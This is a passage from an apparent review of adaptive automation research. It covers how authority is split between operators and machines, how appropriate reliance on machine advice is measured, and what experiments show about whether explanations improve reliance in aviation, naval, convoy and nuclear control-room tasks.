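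This arrangement lets the operator make many decisions beforehand, when she is rested and can think about them. It also lets the machine act on its own when a delay could be fatal. Its weakness is that somebody has to list the emergencies in advance, and the machine has to determine during the mission whether one of them is happening. If its sensors mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, its emergency permission also allows it to act on that mistake.

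Inagaki and Sheridan also favour a mixture, in which the machine can take authority and the human can take it back. Such a system needs a rule to stop them from repeatedly reversing each other's changes. Veyrié and colleagues warn that automation that switches back and forth can undermine trust and accountability. If an operator takes a task back, the machine could leave it with her for several minutes unless the danger has clearly grown. Otherwise, the measurement that led the machine to take over will probably lead it to do so again straight away.

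### A pilot who doesn't answer

Suppose a small jet loses cabin pressure and its only pilot passes out. If the aircraft needs his consent to act, it requests permission to descend to thicker air and gets no reply. In Inagaki and Sheridan's formula, r is zero, so warnings prevent no accidents. The main reasons for giving the pilot the final say are his knowledge and judgement, and he can no longer use either.

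Under veto, the aircraft announces the descent, counts down and then descends. A pilot who is awake and has a reason to stay high can cancel it. An unnecessary descent might disrupt the flight or bring the aircraft closer to other traffic, but staying at altitude with an unconscious pilot would be far worse. The countdown therefore has to be short, and the descent must not depend on a response from the pilot.

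A half-conscious pilot is a harder case because lack of oxygen can impair people's judgement without their noticing. He may feel fine and cancel a descent he needs. The aircraft could ask him to type a short code from the screen before it accepts the cancellation, which would provide some evidence that he can still read and think. But this would also slow down a healthy pilot dealing with a second emergency, such as another aircraft directly below. Designers have to decide which of these pilots to favour, and the rarer case may deserve priority if its consequences are worse.

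### A controller who is waiting on purpose

CODA's assistant can't tell whether a controller is delaying a routine task on purpose or hasn't got round to it. For example, she may hold off handing an aircraft over to the next sector because she might need to turn it to make room for another flight. After the handover, once the crew has changed radio frequency, she can no longer speak to them.

The assistant correctly detects that the controller hasn't acted but wrongly concludes that she should have. Needless interventions like this occur with probability f × n, where n is the chance of correctly detecting her inaction, so better monitoring that raised n from 0.9 to 1 would make them more common. To avoid them, the assistant would need to know why she was waiting, which eye-tracking or a brain recording is unlikely to reveal.

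The controller should keep the final say here because an early handover could remove an option she needs to keep two aircraft apart, while a late one usually does little harm. A veto is a poor safeguard because she may miss the countdown. Requiring her consent is safer for this task, but repeated requests would distract her. She could instead mark the flight "hold" once, which would give the assistant the information it lacked. The hold should expire or prompt a reminder in case she forgets it, and should never silence a warning that two aircraft are getting too close.

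Software that checks only whether someone has done an expected task may not distinguish the unconscious pilot from the waiting controller. Checking for other activity would show the difference, because the controller is still talking to pilots and moving flights around her screen, while the unconscious pilot isn't responding to anything. A machine should therefore need much stronger grounds to overrule someone who is plainly working than to act for someone who has stopped responding.

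## What appropriate reliance means and how to measure it

Whoever has the final say over a change of control will sometimes get it wrong, and researchers comparing designs need a way to count those mistakes. How often people use the machine is a poor measure, because more use helps only when the machine is the better choice.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) supplied much of the vocabulary. It defines trust as the attitude that something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could be harmed. Reliance is the behavior that follows. Its examples of inappropriate reliance include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew didn't intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills did the opposite, rejecting automatic controllers and losing much of the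 benefit.

Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may use a machine she trusts less than the alternative. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which people search an aerial image for a target, with a choice of two helpers. An automated assistant immediately displays an arrow that is right 70% of the time. A human commander's arrow is always right but arrives five seconds later. Someone who simply waits for the commander's arrow loses five seconds on every search, so the automated assistant is the better choice unless a wrong arrow wastes more than about 17 seconds.

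### Matching trust to the machine

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust can lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse. Because trust can be right on average but wrong in most particular cases, they also define resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the machine's capability changes. Specificity is how closely that trust is tied to a particular function or to current conditions, rather than to the system as a whole.

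Suppose the warship's machine correctly labels 57 of 60 ships but only 23 of 40 aircraft, or 80 of the 100 tracks. An operator who expects it to be right 80% of the time on everything is well calibrated overall, but she trusts it too little on ships and far too much on aircraft. If she can identify 80% of aircraft herself, she could accept every ship label and identify the aircraft on her own, getting 57 + 32 = 89 tracks right without having to spot any of the machine's errors.

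### Three operators, 100 recommendations

Often the cases don't divide so neatly, and the operator has to judge each recommendation on its merits. In another invented example, a machine gives 100 recommendations, 80 of them right. Each decision has only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer.

| Operator | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
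|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 76 | 14 | 90 | 82 |
| B | 76 | 8 | 84 | 88 |
| C | 79 | 19 | 98 | 80 |

Operator B, who uses the machine least, makes the most correct decisions. Operator C uses it most and makes 80 correct decisions, the same number as someone who accepts everything without looking.

The usual measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong advice a person accepts, which is 70% for A, 40% for B and 95% for C. Under-reliance is the share of right advice a person rejects, which is 5% for both A and B and about 1% for C. The two rates have to be kept separate because a single rate of agreement with the machine would rank C first.

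The number of correct decisions ranks these three operators correctly only because they all used the same machine. It measures the combined performance of human and machine, so if an upgrade made the machine right 95 times in 100, an operator who accepted everything would make 95 correct decisions and beat B's 88 without exercising any judgement.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well an operator can tell right recommendations from wrong ones and how willing she is to accept recommendations in general. It assumes that each recommendation gives her an impression of how likely it is to be right, and that she accepts it when that impression exceeds a threshold. Right recommendations make a stronger impression on average, but some wrong ones make a stronger impression than some right ones.

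Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the theory to advice by treating the acceptance of right advice as a hit and the acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, and assuming that impressions vary equally in both groups,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong advice make, measured in units of their spread. It is zero for someone who can't tell them apart. Bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative value means that she tends to accept.

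| Operator | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.12 | −1.08 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −1.94 |

Telling A to be more sceptical would be bad advice, even though all three lean towards accepting. If her sensitivity stays at 1.12, the best possible threshold gives her about 82 correct decisions, which she already makes. At a neutral threshold (c = 0), she would reject 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations but also 23 of the 80 right ones, leaving her with 71 correct decisions. To catch up with B, she has to get better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones.

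The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong recommendation did four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the neutral threshold would be best for A. It would reduce total harm from 60 units to 46, even though she would make more mistakes.

C's sensitivity (d′) of 0.60 is barely higher than the score for accepting every recommendation blindly. d′ can't be calculated when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, so researchers adjust such rates slightly. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, replace a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases. With that adjustment, someone who accepted all 100 recommendations blindly would have rates of 0.994 and 0.975 and a d′ of 0.54, even though their true sensitivity is zero.

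An experiment can find that reliance improved without any sign that people became more sensitive to whether advice was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice.

### What the operator would have decided alone

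When A accepts a wrong recommendation, the machine may have misled her, or she may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. To tell these apart, researchers ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed did this. Ten of the 22 used a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

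- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the machine was right. It is the share in which she switched to the machine's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which the person was right at first and the machine was wrong. It is the share in which she kept her own answer.

Suppose A's first answer was wrong on 16 of the 80 tracks that the machine got right, and she switched to the machine's answer on 12 of them. Her RAIR is 12/16, or 0.75. On the 20 tracks that the machine got wrong, she was right at first on 15 and kept her answer on six, so her RSR is 6/15, or 0.40. On the other five, she and the machine made the same mistake. She therefore ended up agreeing with the machine's wrong answer on 14 tracks, but it misled her on only nine of them.

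These measures can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with a higher RAIR but a lower RSR, so reporting only one would have been misleading. People can also rely on AI too little. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time.

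Berger and colleagues calculate sensitivity from disagreements alone. Calculated this way, A's d′ is 0.42. It rises to 1.12 when all 100 tracks are counted, because these include the tracks she could identify unaided. Values of d′ from different studies are comparable only if the studies counted the same kind of case.

Appropriate reliance is usually defined as accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this definition doesn't distinguish between two failings: misjudging how often the machine errs, and knowing how often it errs but still choosing badly in a particular case. The definition also counts every mistake equally, whether the machine's answer was slightly or far less likely to be right than the person's own.

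Their alternative compares her with an ideal decision-maker who has the same two answers to choose from. A and the machine disagreed on 31 tracks. Someone who always sided with whichever was right would finish with 95 correct decisions, missing only the five tracks that both got wrong. The machine was right in 16 of the disagreements, but A sided with it in 21. An ideal decision-maker who had to side with it 21 times would make five more errors and finish with 90. A finished with 82. She therefore lost five correct decisions by siding with the machine too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and eight by siding with it on the wrong occasions, which they call discrimination loss.

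Telling A how accurate the machine is might reduce the first loss, but reducing the second requires a display that helps her see which recommendations are doubtful. The calculation gives a high estimate of the ideal decision-maker's performance, because it assumes that the information on the screen was enough to settle every disagreement. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a more cautious lower bound.

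### Judging a handover

In task allocation, the operator's state matters as much as the machine's accuracy. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, notes that in general, whether reliance is appropriate depends on the relative accuracy of the person and the machine. In adaptive automation, which of the two is more accurate can change within minutes. Suppose a machine identifies 80% of tracks correctly, while an operator identifies 90% when she is calm and 65% when she is overloaded. Handing the task to the machine raises accuracy by 15 percentage points when she is overloaded but lowers it by 10 when she is calm.

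If 30 of 100 tracks arrive while the operator is overloaded, she gets 82.5 right on average when she handles them all herself, and the machine gets 80 right when it handles them all. If she hands tracks to the machine only when she is overloaded, the average is 87 right. If she hands them over only when she is calm, she uses the machine more than twice as much, and the average is 75.5.

Sensitivity and bias apply to the handover trigger too. A hit is a handover when she is overloaded, and a false alarm is a handover when she is calm. A trigger that hands over in 80% of overloaded moments and 20% of calm ones brings the total to 84.7. If it handed over in 60% of calm moments instead of 20%, the total would fall to 81.9, and she would do better without adaptive automation.

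Nobody knows whether the operator is overloaded, so the rule has to use a probability. If p is the chance that she is overloaded, her expected accuracy is 0.90 − 0.25p, which drops below the machine's 0.80 once p exceeds 0.4. The extra work that Rowan found after each switch would raise that threshold.

Researchers should judge each handover by whether it gave the task to the operator or the machine, whichever was more likely to be correct in the conditions at the time, and not by what happened to the next track. An operator who keeps the task in calm conditions and gets a track wrong still made the right choice, because she was more likely than the machine to be correct. Researchers therefore have to measure beforehand how well the operator and the machine each do the task alone, in both calm and busy conditions.

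### Questionnaires and glances

Asking people how far they trust the machine would be much easier, and their answers are somewhat related to their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on an AI system also followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. But even a perfect correlation would not show whether their reliance was calibrated, because C could report great trust and act on it consistently.

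A trust score also can't show whether an operator trusts a machine too much or too little unless researchers compare it with how well the machine performs. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a study of flight decisions around dangerous weather, interprets high scores on a trust scale as overtrust and low ones as distrust, but high trust is accurate if the machine is excellent. It would be more useful to ask the operator how many of the next ten aircraft labels she expects to be right, because researchers can compare her answer with the result.

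Observing operators has similar limits. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced UK rail signallers as they supervised software that sets routes for trains. Every five seconds for 90 minutes, an observer recorded what the signaller was doing. Signallers who intervened least reported more trust in the software and a better understanding of it. Reported trust did not differ between those who monitored the software most and those who monitored it least, though with 19 people in the analysis, the study could have missed a modest difference. It also didn't score whether the interventions were right, so the frequent interveners may have been too suspicious or may have had good reasons.

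In the pilot study, some signallers leaned back with their hands behind their heads, and the observer could not tell whether they were looking at the screens. An eye tracker would have shown whether they were, but not why. Tatasciore and colleagues cite theories that people look where they expect to find useful information. A long look at the machine's reasons could therefore come from suspicion or from a confusing display. Someone who seldom checks a machine that is almost always right may have perfectly calibrated trust in it. Two operators could also study the same display for ten seconds and only one of them find the flaw.

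### Why the machine has to make mistakes

If the machine in the example had been right all 100 times, there would have been no wrong advice to reject. C, who accepts nearly everything, would have looked like the best of the three operators.

Comparing operators reliably also takes more than a few wrong recommendations. Operator A accepted 14 of 20, but with so few cases her long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Operator B accepted 8 of 20, which gives a range of about 22% to 61%. Because the ranges overlap, even 20 wrong recommendations each don't firmly establish that B is better at rejecting wrong advice.

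The kind of error also matters. Tatasciore and colleagues had students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, and software gave them advice that was wrong in a quarter of the missions. In a tenth of the missions where the advice was right, the software made an error that didn't change its recommendation. If every error had made the advice wrong, participants could have scored well by rejecting the advice whenever they noticed one, without working out whether it mattered.

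Frequent errors make an experiment less like real work, though, because people have less reason to check a machine that seldom fails. Researchers could instead give each of 100 crews a long session with a single error. They would learn what share of crews catch a rare error, but one error per crew is too few to calculate any one crew's sensitivity.

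## Does explaining advice improve reliance?

Researchers have run far more experiments on advice transparency than on allocation transparency. In a typical experiment, a machine recommends a vehicle or route, and people see more or less of its reasoning before they accept or reject the recommendation. These experiments apply only indirectly to adaptive automation, but they test whether people use a machine's reasons well in the easier case, where the reasons concern the task in front of them.

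### Seventeen experiments

For their 2022 review, van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for peer-reviewed experiments published since 2000 and got 1,714 results. They removed 139 duplicates, screened the titles and abstracts of the rest, and read 59 papers in full. The 17 that met their criteria each compared less transparency with more in safety-critical work, and measured situation awareness, workload or performance. Just over half of the 17 concerned military tasks.

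The results depended on what participants had to do. In six experiments, they accepted or rejected the machine's proposals. Transparency helped them both accept good proposals and reject bad ones in three of these experiments, one found no such effect, and none found higher workload. In five others, participants supervised a machine and stepped in when necessary, and performance again tended to be better with transparency. In the remaining six, they only watched, so we can learn little about performance from those experiments.

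Nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness. Some found an improvement and others found no effect, and the choice of measure may explain part of the difference. In one experiment, a quiz about the situation showed a benefit, but the same participants' ratings of their own awareness did not. Those ratings may have measured confidence instead.

Only two experiments found that transparency raised workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer. In the other, participants who guided a robot around a track reported more physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra text they had to read. Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency is promising for people who respond to proposals or supervise a machine, and that it need not add to their mental workload.

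The review reached that conclusion by comparing outcomes. It could not estimate an average effect because the 17 papers reported their statistics too differently to pool. In twelve of the experiments, the participants were not experts in the task and were typically students. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. An experiment with ten people can easily miss a real benefit and then appear in the review as "no effect".

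Meta-analyses avoid some of these problems by combining results from separate experiments, but two of them reach different conclusions. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) cites one by Sargent, Walters and Wickens as evidence that explaining a machine's reasoning usually improves performance, particularly when people respond to its suggestions. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. These results are compatible if transparency helps with some designs and tasks but has no effect or does harm with others. The individual experiments give a better idea of which designs and tasks benefit.

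### Choosing a vehicle

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people 120 simulated missions each. In each mission, the participant had to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. The choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The importance of each criterion changed between missions, and a hazard on a vehicle's path, such as a thunderstorm, altered that vehicle's figures. Software called the Recommender took these factors into account and proposed a vehicle.

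All participants saw the software's final score for each vehicle on each criterion. Half also saw how it had reached the scores, including which hazards it counted and how much it added or subtracted for each. The software was reliable in 90% of missions for some participants and 65% for others.

People with the fuller display averaged 13.5 seconds to make a correct decision, compared with 18.0 for the rest. They also rated their workload lower, at 53.0 out of 100 versus 57.6. Their trust in the software was no different, although trust depended heavily on how reliable it was.

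When the advice was right, the fuller display raised the success rate from 88% to 94%, mostly among people with the less reliable software. To succeed, people had to accept the advice and correctly judge whether the figures behind it were accurate. Errors in the figures are easier to find when the working is on the screen, so some of the gain may come from better judgement of the figures rather than better choices of vehicle.

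When the advice was wrong, the fuller display made no clear difference. With the more reliable software, people rejected about two-thirds of the wrong recommendations whichever display they had. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that these participants saw little reason to study the extra detail because the software was nearly always right. The evidence is thin, since each participant in this group received at most 12 wrong recommendations.

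Tatasciore and colleagues used the same kind of mission with 131 students and advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Each student used both a sparse display, which showed only how the software weighted the criteria, and a full one, which showed its calculations. With the full display, students accepted 91% of correct advice instead of 86%, and rejected 73% of wrong advice instead of 72%. They therefore made about four more correct decisions in every 100 missions, nearly all of them by accepting correct advice.

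The students had become more inclined to agree with the software, but their ability to tell right advice from wrong must have improved too. If the display had only made the software more persuasive, the group averages imply that they would have accepted more wrong advice than they did, rejecting only about 63% of it. This improvement isn't guaranteed. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with uncrewed vehicles, by Bhaskara and colleagues, in which more transparency left people worse at distinguishing good advice from bad.

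### When the machine reports its confidence

About half of the students also saw a message that the software was either "highly" or "somewhat" confident in its advice, which their training had explained meant it would be right 90% or 60% of the time. These students rejected more of the wrong advice when the software was somewhat confident than when it was highly confident (74% compared with 64%), but they also accepted less of the right advice (87% compared with 91%). Overall, they did no better than the students who didn't see the message.

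Part of the difficulty is that the less confident advice was still right 60% of the time, so a student who rejected all of it would have been wrong more often than right. In an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on ice forming on aircraft, which Tatasciore and colleagues compare with their own, advice marked as low confidence was right only 25% of the time. Some pilots did the opposite of what it recommended, which worked well. Confidence information is most useful when it sometimes justifies a different decision. Otherwise it can at best show people what to check more closely, and the students' extra checking did not help, even when they had the full display.

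### Finding the hostile ship

Patton and colleagues gave 126 people an online task that required them to gather their own evidence. Each participant steered a ship among six others, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by closing in on it or shadowed it by copying its moves. Because all the ships sometimes moved at random, participants needed many moves to identify the hostile one. In earlier studies, people without help had identified it only about half the time.

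After five moves, an automated aid began to highlight the most suspicious ship in yellow. The aid was right in 87% of trials, and people who used it were right in 75%. Half of them also saw a line of text explaining why the ship was highlighted, such as that it had shadowed theirs on 13 of the last 15 moves.

Showing a reason raised average trust from 5.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale but did not measurably improve accuracy. When the aid highlighted the wrong ship, people followed it in 74% of their answers if they saw a reason and 68% if they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet participants seem to have read the reason. When it first appeared, they paused for 2.3 seconds before their next move, compared with 1.7 seconds for the move before.

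Perhaps the text told them little that they couldn't already see. Once the highlight had drawn their attention to the right ship, they could tell what it was doing. When they picked the right ship, they also named the right behaviour 93% of the time. Patton and colleagues suggest another explanation, that tracking six moving ships left people with too little memory to use the reason. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. If the second is right, it is discouraging for adaptive automation, which is most likely to take over when the operator is overloaded in this way.

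### A reason that helped and a detail that didn't

The strongest evidence that giving reasons can help people catch a machine's mistakes comes from the convoy experiment with the RoboLeader agent. Wright (2016), in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, had 60 people supervise three vehicles while they watched camera feeds for threats and answered messages from their commander. Over three missions, RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. One group of 20 saw only the suggestions, a second also saw the reasons, and a third also saw the reasons and how old the information behind them was.

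People who saw no reason for the suggestions accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong ones, about as many as expected by chance. Those who saw the reason accepted 1.14. Those who saw both the reason and the age of the information accepted 2.65, which, with groups of 20, is too close to 3.25 to count as an improvement over seeing no reason.

The reason probably helped because the commander's messages sometimes contradicted the information RoboLeader was using. A participant who knew which hazard RoboLeader's advice was meant to avoid could compare the advice with what the commander had reported about that hazard. Without the reason, she had to work out which of several messages mattered.

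The third group's result is harder to explain. Wright suggests that the extra information began to overwhelm people, but this group rated its workload no higher than the second group did and took only slightly longer to decide. A more likely cause is that a report's age was hard to interpret, so some participants may have given up on evaluating the reason and accepted the suggestion.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that two is the right number of items. A different third item, such as "commander reports road clear", might have reduced mistakes further. The lesson for a takeover display is to leave out facts the operator can't interpret, however relevant they are to the machine. Letting operators choose how much detail to see may not solve this. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, found that operators were no more accurate when they could choose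 than when the setting was fixed.

In a second experiment, Wright gave participants information about the alternative route as well as the current one. They rejected more of RoboLeader's suggestions than in the first experiment, regardless of how much of its reasoning they could see, and showing the reason had little further effect on complacency. Also showing how old the information was again made performance worse, and participants decided faster, as if they had stopped thinking the suggestions through.

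### Nuclear control rooms

Students choosing between imaginary vehicles may behave differently from professionals running a dangerous plant. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested licensed crews in three experiments in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator.

In the first two experiments, the automation worked on individual components and included controllers, automatic programs, and interlocks, which block unsafe combinations of actions. Such automation can change how a plant behaves without the crew noticing. The transparent version marked automatic activity next to the relevant component, and provided more detailed displays and spoken messages. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews with this version responded faster to disturbances, noticed more abnormal readings, achieved more of their goals and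 found the work less complex. In the second experiment, crews rated their awareness higher when messages explained why equipment had failed, but not when messages reported only what had failed.

In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures to start up the plant from cold, while the crew monitored it and intervened if it was interrupted. Extra displays showed which step it had reached, what it had done and what it would do next. Crews with these displays reported no lower workload and achieved no more of their goals than crews who had to infer the automation's progress from the plant's readings. They were also worse at noticing abnormal readings and checked the plant less often.

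This result should worry designers of adaptive automation most, because the machine had taken over work that a crew would otherwise do. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews couldn't watch the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. But the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the way the crew saw it, so either change could explain the result. To find out which, researchers would have to show the same information about procedures on the crew's normal displays. CODA's research prototype runs the same risk because it puts the assistant's reasons on a separate screen.

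### Explanations from AI models

Computer scientists have studied a similar question with AI models that classify or answer questions, with more discouraging results. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) summarises earlier experiments as showing that explanations leave over-reliance unchanged or make it worse, unless the design forces people to engage with the task.

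One experiment that Guo and colleagues re-analysed shows how this happens. Online participants answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone. Explanations improved decisions when the AI was right but worsened them when it was wrong, so there was no measurable gain overall.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes testing whether a person and an AI together outperform either one alone, which is stricter than testing whether explanations improve people's scores. In several studies, people with explanations did better than people without them, but never better than the AI by itself. Blind trust in a more accurate AI would produce the same result. Teams rarely pass the stricter test when explanations only mark which parts of the input influenced the AI. They have passed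 it in some maze-solving and question-answering tasks, where explanations let people check the AI's answer.

By this standard, participants did better in the vehicle experiment than in the search for hostile ships. Tatasciore and colleagues' students made about 87% of decisions correctly with the full display, while the software was right 75% of the time. Patton and colleagues' participants were right 75% of the time with an aid that was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all of its advice.

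Some explanations may work because they take little effort to check. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, people have little reason to check it. Suppose that acting on wrong advice wastes a minute, and that a check always reveals the mistake. If the advice is wrong 35% of the time, each check saves an average of 21 seconds, not counting the time spent checking. If it is wrong 10% of the time, each check saves only six. A display that shortens a check from 15 seconds to ten saves time for people using the less reliable software, who already had good reason to check. But for people using the more reliable software, checking still takes longer than the time it saves. This would explain why Gegoff and colleagues found that a fuller display did not help people catch the rare mistakes of reliable software.

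Checking advice is more worthwhile when the stakes are higher. If wrong advice wasted five minutes, checking the reliable machine would save 30 seconds and be worth doing with either display. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* cites evidence that real people likewise engage with explanations more often when good performance earns them more.

Researchers also disagree about which error is more common. The 2022 paper describes over-reliance as the most frequent error in studies of AI advice, whereas *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 systematic review that found under-reliance more common, with large differences between settings. This matters because many explanations make people more willing to accept advice in general. Such an explanation could be useful for operators who reject too much good advice, even if it taught them nothing about when the machine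 is wrong, but it would be harmful for those who already accept nearly everything.

### Better judgement or more information?

The table shows what happened in four of the experiments when people saw more of the machine's reasoning. For Wright's first experiment, it compares the group that saw no reason with the group that saw only the reason.

| Experiment | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Time to decide | Workload | Trust |
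|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues | 88% to 94%, including judging the figures | No clear change | 18.0 to 13.5 seconds | Lower | No clear change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | 86% to 91% | No clear change | 11.7 to 10.7 seconds | Lower | Higher |
| Patton and colleagues | Not reported separately | No clear change | No clear change in number of moves | Not measured | Higher |
| Wright | No clear change | 46% to 81% | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

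The trust ratings don't support the view, usual among advocates of transparency, that it improves reliance by calibrating people's trust. Participants in Gegoff and colleagues' study improved with no change in how much they trusted the software, and those in Patton and colleagues' study trusted the aid more but didn't improve. In Wright's first experiment, the group that caught the most mistakes gave RoboLeader the lowest trust ratings, significantly lower than those from the group that also saw the age of the information.

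*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* tested the idea more directly, with another set of uncrewed-vehicle missions. Whenever participants' trust was inappropriate, they received a message asking them to take their time and check the display carefully. The messages did not make them more accurate, but a more transparent display did, so giving people information they can check seems more useful than reminding them to check.

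People could, however, have learned when to doubt the machine without a general trust rating showing it. Gegoff and colleagues interpret their results this way, and the improved sensitivity of Tatasciore and colleagues' students is consistent with this interpretation. But people who had learned this should have rejected more of the machine's wrong advice, and they did not clearly do so in either experiment.

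A simpler explanation for the vehicle results is that the full display does part of the task for the participant. To choose a vehicle without help, a participant has to find the relevant hazards, adjust each score and compare the totals. The full display shows the results of these sums, so it would speed up the task even for someone who ignored the recommendation. When the software makes a mistake, the sums on the screen are wrong too, and the participant has to redo them. Explanations that worked this way would help people when the advice is right and do little for them when it is wrong, which is the pattern in both experiments.

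The students' practice missions provide some support for this. Without any software, they chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time. They did no better with the recommendation and the sparse display, and improved only with the full display, to about 87%. The comparison is rough because there were only 20 practice missions and the students did them first, but it suggests that they gained more from seeing the calculations than from the advice itself.

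In some experiments, explanations achieved little because they added little to what people already knew. The line of text about the hostile ship described movements that people could already see. In Wright's second experiment, participants knew more about the routes, and RoboLeader's reasons made less difference to them.

It fits Wright's first experiment less well, since there the reason made people much better at rejecting wrong advice. They had more room to improve, because without the reason they caught fewer than half of the mistakes, whereas the students choosing vehicles caught 72% even with the sparse display. The check was also easier, because comparing one stated hazard with one message takes a few seconds, while a student who noticed that the software had overlooked a thunderstorm still had to work out whether this changed which vehicle was better.

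To separate the two explanations, researchers could show a third group the software's calculations without its recommendation. If that group did as well as people who saw both, the benefit would come from the information and not from a better understanding of the machine. None of these experiments included such a group.

Experiments on takeovers will need a control for the information in an explanation even more than experiments on advice do. Suppose a warship's automation takes over the northern sector and displays "14 unidentified tracks, limit 10" as the reason. If operators who see this message perform better than operators who don't, the count alone might have helped them by reminding them how much work was waiting. A fair test would show both groups the count but tell only one group that it was the reason for the takeover.

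## Experiments that vary both what operators see and what they control

An operator may see why the machine is taking over a task but be unable to stop it, or the reverse. To find out how much the explanation and the control each matter, researchers have to vary both in one experiment, as Vogl and colleagues did in 2025 with 24 U.S. Army aviators. Their display gave reasons for takeovers rather than for advice, so the experiment bears more directly on adaptive automation than those with vehicles and convoys do.

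### Four tasks and a panel

The aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator. They pressed a button within five seconds when a warning light came on, retuned a radio when they heard their call sign, held a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them near a set level. Software could take over any of these tasks. The researchers set it to score about 80%, or 85% on the joystick task, which is as well as a novice would do or slightly better, so handing everything over was not always the best choice.

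The trigger was a workload model, because Vogl and colleagues don't think physiological measurements are ready for this job. The model assigned a score to each of 192 possible combinations of tasks. The software looked up the score for the current combination and, because it had the script, projected the score five seconds ahead. When the score rose above an upper limit, the software selected the task whose removal would reduce workload most. When the score fell below a lower limit, it selected a task to return. Each combination had the same score for every aviator, however well they were coping.

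Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions. In the two voluntary sessions, a switch turned red to suggest handing over a task, or green to suggest taking one back, and the aviator decided whether to do so. In the two forced sessions, the software made the change and the aviator couldn't reverse it. One session of each kind included a panel that displayed the workload score and the limits. In the other two, the aviators saw only the switches.

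Information about the trigger was only partly hidden, because a trained aviator who saw a switch turn red could infer that the score had crossed the upper limit. The experiment therefore compared having a lot of information about the trigger with having a little.

### The conclusion and the table

Vogl and colleagues concluded that the visible panel raised workload and lowered situation awareness, while voluntary handoffs improved awareness and trust. They judged a hidden panel with voluntary handoffs the best combination, and advised Army designers to hide the reasons by default and show them in training, in quieter phases or on request.

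The researchers' own averages don't clearly support the advice about the panel. Before the analysis, they reversed the sign of every performance score so that a higher number would mean more workload. A multitasking score of 0.83 appears in their table as −0.83. The table below restores the original signs.

| Measure | Hidden, forced | Hidden, voluntary | Visible, forced | Visible, voluntary | Better if |
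|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Workload rating (0–100) | 61.09 | 61.76 | 62.20 | 59.88 | Lower |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 | Higher |
| Warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 | Higher |
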